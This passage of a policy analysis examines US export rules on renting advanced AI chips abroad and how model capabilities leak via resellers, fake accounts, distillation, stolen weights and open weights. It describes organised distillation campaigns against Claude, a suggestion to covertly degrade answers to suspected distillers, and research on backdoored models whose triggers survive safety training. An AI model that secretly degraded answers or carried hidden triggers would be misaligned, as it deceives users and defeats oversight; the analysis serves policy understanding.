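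ChinaTalk checked its total for China, which includes chips rented abroad, by estimating how much computing power the country's AI work would need. The second estimate was almost the same, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the writer admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the match is not strong evidence. Alongside its original estimate, ChinaTalk recommended requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because the US government cannot otherwise know how much computing power China uses. The November rule could help with this even if it blocked few deals, because suppliers now have to ask about their customers.

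### Section 744.24

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, covers the export, reexport and transfer of advanced chips, or servers containing them. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up over all the chips that serve those companies. Group D:5 includes Iraq as well as China, so the rule also covers a bank based in Baghdad, although BIS plainly wrote it with China in mind.

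No licence exceptions apply, but BIS will review applications case by case. Direct sales to the same companies still mostly face a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company outside China therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent the strongest chips than to buy them.

BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, so the supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre whose contracts promise its customers secrecy could therefore lose its supply of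 chips even if none of those customers is Chinese.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 5,000 chips for European customers and a year later leases 2,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. A new owner would need one too, even if it had no part in the original purchase. WilmerHale found no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about these later obligations, according to Jones Day.

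Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", in BIS's words. This threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) listed as an open question what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days are up.

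Commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS and the chips do nothing else for the Chinese customer. One example is the software that picks the next video on TikTok. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, so an online shop could rent chips to recommend shoes but not to run a chatbot that describes them. Katten also noticed that the preamble contradicts the text of the regulation. The text exempts recommender systems without a time limit, while the preamble allows data centres to continue serving them for 90 days and then requires a licence. Katten advised companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

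### What 12 million TPP can do

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s needed to cross the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

National Law Review calculated that 334 B200 chips, at 36,000 TPP each, would reach the threshold. That is about five of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. Only 86 of the newer Rubin chips, at 140,000 TPP each, would reach it. If ByteDance's deal with Aolani was for B200s, it came to about 1.3 billion TPP, over 100 times the threshold.

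To see what a customer could do just below the limit, the TPP has to be turned back into operations. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, or about ten times as much. In a full year the same chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly enough to train Meituan's LongCat 2.0. DeepSeek-V3 took almost 2.8 million chip-hours on processors about as fast as the H100, so 757 H100s could repeat that run in

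2,800,000 ÷ (757 × 24) ≈ 154 days.

A model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, would take more than ten years to train. The limit therefore stops a Chinese company from training a very large model from scratch at a single foreign site, but allows it to train one that would have been impressive at the end of 2024.

It also leaves room for post-training an existing large model. A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, with a combined TPP of 12.8 million. That is only 7 per cent above the limit, and NVIDIA's chips are easier to train with. A developer could do the main training on chips in China and rent a few hundred H100s abroad for the post-training without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

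WilmerHale called the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. But that rule would have counted all the chips a buyer imported, however they were used, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that reaches companies from the listed countries. A data centre with 100,000 chips and no such customers is therefore not affected.

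It is less clear whose use BIS adds together when it applies the threshold. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer, but WilmerHale's summary counts all the computing power that covered companies receive at a data centre. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together push the data centre's operator over the threshold, although none could train much on its own. Katten advised operators to track the amount for each customer group. Companies can use the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, to ask BIS to settle the point.

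### Split orders, intermediaries and takeovers

The simplest way to stay below the limit is to rent from several providers. BIS partly guarded against this by counting "linked data centres" as one, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. An operator in Johor therefore cannot divide a Chinese customer's 2,000 chips between three connected buildings and treat each as a separate data centre.

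A Beijing laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies without any of them crossing the threshold. In 90 days, the 7,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. The laboratory would struggle to train one model across all ten sites, because chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and quickly. But it could use the chips to serve customers or to run experiments, which may take most of the computing power used to develop a new model. If the laboratory did join the sites with its own software, they might well count as linked, but the providers might not know.

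An older control limits this tactic. BIS now reads the 2023 rule as requiring a licence if a company from a listed country uses more than half of the computing power of a data centre of any size. A provider with 1,000 H100s could not lease 700 of them to a Beijing laboratory without a licence. To avoid needing one, the laboratory would have to spread its orders among larger providers with many other customers.

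A Chinese company could also have a firm from another country sign the contract. Suppose a Singaporean firm rents 3,000 H100s in Thailand, trains a model and delivers it to a client in Hangzhou. The words "to or for" cover this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quoted the preamble, which extends the rule to customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies, take part in the training or provide the models to them. Such arrangements are hard to detect. The supplier has to ask who owns the data centre's customers, but the truthful answer here is Singaporeans, which doesn't show who will receive the model. Katten suggested that operators ask customers what they are training and write audit and termination rights into their contracts. A firm hiding its client would still sign such a contract, but could lose its access if someone found out.

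The wording may also cover more than BIS intended. A French developer that rents chips in Spain and later sells its model to a carmaker in Shanghai is providing a model to a Chinese company. Taken literally, the rule would require a licence for chips going to the Spanish data centre if the supplier knew about the sale. If publishing weights also counted as providing a model, the same would apply to most developers of open-weight models.

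Ownership can change during a lease. If a company in Shenzhen buys a Singaporean start-up that rents 2,000 H100s, the start-up gains a Chinese ultimate parent, and its supplier needs a licence to keep serving it. A harder case is a Chinese company that spins off its AI team as a Singaporean firm and keeps a 40 per cent stake. The spin-off might then have no Chinese parent under the headquarters test. BIS tells suppliers to look for indirect ownership and control so that companies cannot escape the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, and Holland & Knight takes this to mean that "ultimate parent" covers more than ownership alone. But the instruction concerns what a supplier should find out, and it does not clearly settle whether a 40 per cent stake creates a licence requirement.

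The largest gap is renting chips inside the United States, which requires none of these arrangements. Section 744.24 applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in Virginia. Renting 800 H100s in Johor to a Shenzhen company requires a licence, but under this rule the company could rent 80,000 in Virginia without one. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably do rent in the United States, though there is much less information about this than about renting in Southeast Asia. American officials can question an operator in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, which makes the exemption less dangerous than it looks, but only if they do so.

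### Five countries, the Emirates and the chip factories

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is aimed at diversion, so it applies whether or not a data centre has Chinese customers. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider the effect on US national security, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian buyer's chances therefore depend partly on its government's record. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

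Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports must list the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption does not cover section 744.24. An American cloud company can import 10,000 chips into Johor without a licence, but it or its supplier needs one if it plans to lease 1,000 H100s there to Alibaba.

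The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment than Singapore. Most shipments to the Emirates need a licence, but applications carry a presumption of approval, and no licence is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. Holland & Knight presented this as a new requirement, while Legal 500 described it as preserving the favourable status Washington gave the Emirates in July 2026. An approved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to acquire chips for a large Chinese tenant, because the rule on data centres applies there too.

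BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it has threatened them with penalties that include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower place in the US export control system. The threat could persuade Malaysia to inspect its data centres more carefully, but it also means a country could lose access because its officials failed to notice what a private company was doing.

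The rest of the rule closes a different route to computing power, in which a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and has a factory in another country make it. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was above the control threshold. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers from the restricted groups and the five newly listed countries. It has also added a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips whose designers it has neither approved nor authorised. The requirement affects Israeli designers, because only companies from certain other countries can count as "authorised". Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for those that BIS had not already approved.

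### Were the earlier deals already illegal?

BIS presented part of the rule as a clarification of the 2023 rule. It now says the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, and chips in a data centre where such a company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

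The claim could affect many deals the industry had thought lawful. On this reading, if ByteDance was to use most of Aolani's chips, their sale would have needed a licence, even though NVIDIA had raised no objection.

BIS's position has some merit. An operator that builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant is, in the ordinary sense, buying the chips for that tenant, and the tenant gets nearly everything an owner would. If the 2023 rule did not cover this arrangement, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone else to own its servers.

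But the phrase contains no percentage, and the older advisory opinions suggested that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power at all. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called BIS's statements about earlier data centres significant but contestable. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) said the previous rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. National Law Review's article remarked sarcastically that a prohibition most companies had never noticed had existed since 2023.

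Companies must now decide whether to report deals that their lawyers approved at the time. Reporting a deal may mean admitting to a violation that a court would not recognise, but staying silent risks a harsher penalty if BIS is right. Katten recommended getting legal advice before disclosing anything. BIS could have spared companies this choice by applying its interpretation only to future shipments, but it would then have given up any claim over the data centres that Chinese companies already used.

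### The bill that would settle BIS's authority

WilmerHale also doubted whether BIS had the power to issue all of the new rule. BIS's authority is clearest when a supplier ships chips, because the EAR have always let it impose conditions on a shipment. Its case is weaker against a Malaysian operator that already has the chips and only takes on a new customer. BIS can reply that an in-country transfer includes a change of use. But if every new lease is a transfer, BIS is regulating the service of providing computing power, which it used to describe as outside its rules. The government had also weakened its case by supporting a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggested it lacked that authority.

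The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a company blog. It would redefine exports to include remote access to computing power. BIS could then write rules for cloud companies directly, including those in the United States, and require them to check that their customers were unrestricted or licensed. BIS would have to use this new power before the act stopped anyone from renting chips in Virginia.

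The strongest argument against a ban is that the United States would lose something too. The Carnegie Endowment noted that cloud rental lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, keeps customers with American providers and preserves a source of pressure for later, since an operator can close an account at once while a chip in Shenzhen is out of reach. But the government gets this information only if operators keep useful records and officials read them. Requiring American cloud companies to identify large Chinese customers and report their use would secure more of these benefits than leaving the market alone, and could come before any ban.

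Early responses to the November rule came mostly from people who had to comply with it. Law firms told data centres to check who owned their customers and to submit comments. Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such records could help BIS spot a data centre that uses far more power than its declared chips need. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the political motive was that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

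The Remote Access Security Act had not become law when the rule came out. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again, and the first data centres would reach the February deadline with BIS's authority still unsettled. Few operators may want to test that authority in court, because an operator that hopes to buy NVIDIA's next chips has a good reason to apply for a licence even if its lawyers think it does not need one.

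## How model capabilities cross borders in spite of access limits

A company in Shenzhen that cannot buy or rent restricted chips can still query an American model if it obtains an account. The US government has largely let developers decide whom they serve, except during the 18 days of the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

People can get around developers' access limits in four ways, which differ in how much capability they provide. A reseller or a false account lets someone use the model for as long as the account lasts. Distillation permanently gives a rival developer part of the model's ability. Someone who steals the weights gets all of it. And if another developer lawfully publishes an equivalent model, anyone can download that instead.

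### Checking places, owners and people

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each list the countries where people may use their models. Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already could not use Anthropic's commercial services by September 2025, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted, but a Chinese company could sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a rule against this, which bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

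Anthropic said it blocked sales of AI to Chinese firms because Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary cannot easily resist its parent. An executive put Anthropic's lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

Kenari, the invented data centre in Johor with a parent in Shenzhen, could not use Claude under this rule. If the parent owned only 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold, Anthropic could still refuse Kenari on the ground that the parent controlled it.

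Other American developers are less strict. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely military ties. This was legal, and Google permits such use in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms. In June 2026 it suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

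A location check uses a user's internet address to estimate where they are. It is cheap and most people never notice it, but it shows only where the connection seems to come from. OpenAI (2026) banned a group of accounts that probably originated in China and had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that route traffic through another country. A location check also blocks a foreign student in Beijing, and it can make anyone who uses a VPN for privacy look suspicious.

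An ownership check can establish who controls a company, as far as registers and contracts reveal it. It gives no information about individual customers or about what a locally owned company does with its access. It also burdens companies with complicated shareholdings and can shut people out because of who owns their employer. For example, the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of Volvo Cars, so Volvo's engineers in Sweden would seem to be barred from Claude.

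An identity check, such as a passport and a live photograph, can establish that a particular person opened an account, but not who types the questions afterwards or who pays for the answers. It also requires documents from everyone, including people who have none or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because false accounts exploited these routes most, so honest students and researchers also face the extra checks.

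### Resellers and false accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fake accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed one, the operator replaced it.

The buyer can use the model but cannot keep a copy. That may be enough for a programmer in Chengdu who wants help with code, and the harm is probably small. The harm is more serious if the buyer is an intelligence service, but the service has to show its questions to an American company.

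In September 2026 Anthropic accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly reselling access to Claude. It said Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi, and that DeepSeek had done something similar. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

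If the account is accurate, the relayed requests also exposed secrets to Anthropic. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Requests relayed through DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database. The Carnegie Endowment's argument that cloud rental lets Washington watch Chinese companies applies here too, though Anthropic gained this visibility by accident and without the users' consent.

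### What a model's answers can teach

A large model first learns language, facts and general skills in pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens of text and enormous computing power. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, when the developer refines how the model performs particular tasks.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one small example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba had already pretrained the model, so the researchers only had to add to its capabilities. They could also reuse the examples without using OpenAI's models again.

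A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its ways of solving problems, its habits of using software tools and its style. A strong model can also grade a weaker model's attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this. The reasoning that leads to an answer is especially valuable, so developers try to keep outsiders from collecting it. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026).

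But the answers cover only what somebody asked, and they don't include the teacher's weights, training data or the lessons of its failed experiments. The student also needs enough capacity and pretraining to use them, so distillation can't replace chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much will depend on other people's breakthroughs. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

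A rough calculation shows the proportions. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months of 2026. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to

151,000,000 × 2,000 ≈ 300 billion tokens.

That is less than 1 per cent of the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0, but far more than the Shanghai team needed. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) quotes a price of $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable, at which the answers would have cost about $15 million. The same money would buy only about 130 H200 chips at the price of an eight-chip server in China. Older models and shared subscriptions would make the answers even cheaper. Distillation is therefore a cheap option for a developer that already has a good pretrained model.

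Training a model for a narrow task does not require a large budget or the latest teacher model. Military Times reports that researchers in a Chinese military intelligence unit used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to summarise source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside a closed military network. Restricting access to Mythos 5 would not have affected that project.

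### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of organised distillation campaigns in early 2026. Anthropic has given the most figures. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

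| Published | Developer accused | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | About 24,000 for all three developers | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | (included above) | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | (included above) | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |
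| September 2026 | Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million |

DeepSeek, the company that made distillation famous, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February report. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. They also differ widely in exchanges per account, with about 1,150 in the June letter and 43,000 in the September report. The operators may have changed their approach, or Anthropic may have changed what it counted.

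Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, help from other companies. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half the traffic from MiniMax's accounts moved to it within 24 hours. This is good circumstantial evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed are a more independent source of evidence that distillation is common, because they describe it openly. However, they mostly concern smaller models and do not show how Moonshot built Kimi K3.

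In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

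Some details in the advisory conflict with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list could apply to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the advisory's dates for the distillation are wrong. The agencies also count GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use.

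Moonshot could have used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as has been claimed, but it had little time to collect it. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Data collected in those weeks could have improved K3's post-training but came too late to have much effect on its pretraining.

Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' allegations and said American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays one such claim, that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published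 Kimi's weights, whereas Claude is a closed model, and Anthropic says the Chinese developers reached it through fraudulent accounts. Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on pirated books and other people's articles. That weakens the developers' complaint about property but doesn't answer the security argument.

### How much distillation contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts the American lead roughly in half, which falls between these views, but the estimate depends on a guess about how long the lead would be without distillation.

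Better evidence may come from what happens when copying gets harder. Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay to a model due that month, although it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot had reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which cites Reuters.

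These reports rest on anonymous sources, but they suggest that distillation saves Chinese developers some months and that safeguards can reduce that saving. They also show that one company's defences have limited effect, since a rival can switch to another American model.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects safeguards against distillation to affect intermediate releases first, because these depend on post-training. He told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that limits on rented computing power would matter more for pretraining flagship models. If he is right, blocking distillation and restricting chips would slow different parts of model development, and neither could replace the other.

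Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because large-scale copying also requires chips. If the safeguards hold, GLM-5.5 and its successors will help show how much Chinese progress depended on copying.

### What Washington has done about it

Distillation itself is legal, and American developers use it to make small versions of their own models. Using it to copy a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but a Californian company has little prospect of enforcing those terms in Hangzhou. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

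The US government has mostly relied on warnings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo (quoted by ASIS International) that named China among the foreign actors behind distillation campaigns. In July Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an investigation the same month and raised the possibility of sanctions.

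The September advisory told developers to share intelligence, watch for accounts with implausibly heavy use, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that developers can send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. Either tactic could spoil a rival's training data with little effort. Either could also harm innocent customers, because a small company that runs coding agents day and night may look like a distiller. An engineer whose account is blocked knows there is a problem and can appeal, but one who unknowingly gets degraded answers may build on them.

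Supporters of tougher action in Congress proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged lawmakers to pass it and the administration to add the accused developers to the Entity List. A listing would cut those developers off from American goods, so it could deter them even if it blocked no false accounts. But Washington had kept DeepSeek off the list to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to contain China's AI industry.

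All these measures depend on spotting suspicious accounts, but some distillers may not need an account of their own. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts from data vendors. The person who had the original conversation may have passed every check on location, ownership and identity.

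### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and the developer can't cut off access, see the requests or keep the safeguards in place. Export law adds little protection because thieves ignore licensing requirements, so security at the developer's premises matters most.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop:

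| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking services in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same services when the theft is a top priority |

RAND's security levels matter for export policy because country-based restrictions target states. A developer at level 3 might keep out criminals but not the governments that the restriction is meant to exclude. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

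The best-known confirmed losses of weights were leaks rather than espionage. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets on China's behalf, but the files he took concerned chips and data-centre software, not weights. A successful state theft might never become public, so the shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

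Running a stolen frontier model usually requires data-centre hardware, which puts it out of reach of most criminals but not of states (Solicitors Journal, 2026). A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold a terabyte-sized model with a trillion weights, with little to spare. An intelligence service could afford such a server for cyber operations. Chip controls can therefore do little to stop a small team from using a stolen model, though they still limit how widely a country can use it.

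### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes weights, people can obtain them without breaking a rule. The developer can't cut off a user by closing an account, and a user with enough hardware can remove the safeguards through further training. A ban on Chinese users of an American model then withholds only the abilities that the best open-weight model lacks, and by most 2026 estimates that model is four to seven months behind. Distillation can also spread capabilities through open weights. If a Chinese developer copies a skill from Claude and publishes the resulting model, a user in Russia or Iran can get the skill without dealing with Anthropic.

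Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers get around their shortage of chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was so slow after its release in July 2025 that the company publicly acknowledged the problem. But companies elsewhere could run the model on their own chips. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* observed that hosts such as Hugging Face could buy the NVIDIA chips that DeepSeek could not.

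Since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models inside the United States. Singh reports that they cite national security. One worry is that the models could have hidden behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that a model can behave normally until it meets a trigger, and that standard safety training may fail to remove the trigger. An American bank that downloads a Chinese model cannot rule this out by reading the weights. Another worry is dependence, since Chinese officials have considered limiting foreign access to their best models and could stop publishing new ones. Supporters of restrictions can also argue that American companies that host these models extend the reach of Chinese developers, and that a ban would reduce the reward for distilling American models.

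Opponents of restrictions reply that a downloaded model can run on the user's own machines, so prompts need not go to China. Many small and medium-sized American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap. NVIDIA has signed open letters against restrictions, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, has been among the most prominent opponents. The company has a financial interest, because American businesses buy or rent its chips to run Chinese models, but restrictions would still raise those businesses' costs.

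Enforcement would also be difficult. A source at a Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Congress could make it illegal to download and deploy the models, which might discourage companies even though copies would stay online. Such a law could face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in a 2000 case about encryption exports that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether model weights deserve the same protection is unsettled.

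A rule narrower than a full US ban could keep Chinese models out of government systems, power grids and other places where a hidden trigger would do the most damage. That would address the strongest security argument and still let an online shop use Kimi. Neither rule would restore the limits on American models, because anyone outside the United States could still get the same Chinese weights.
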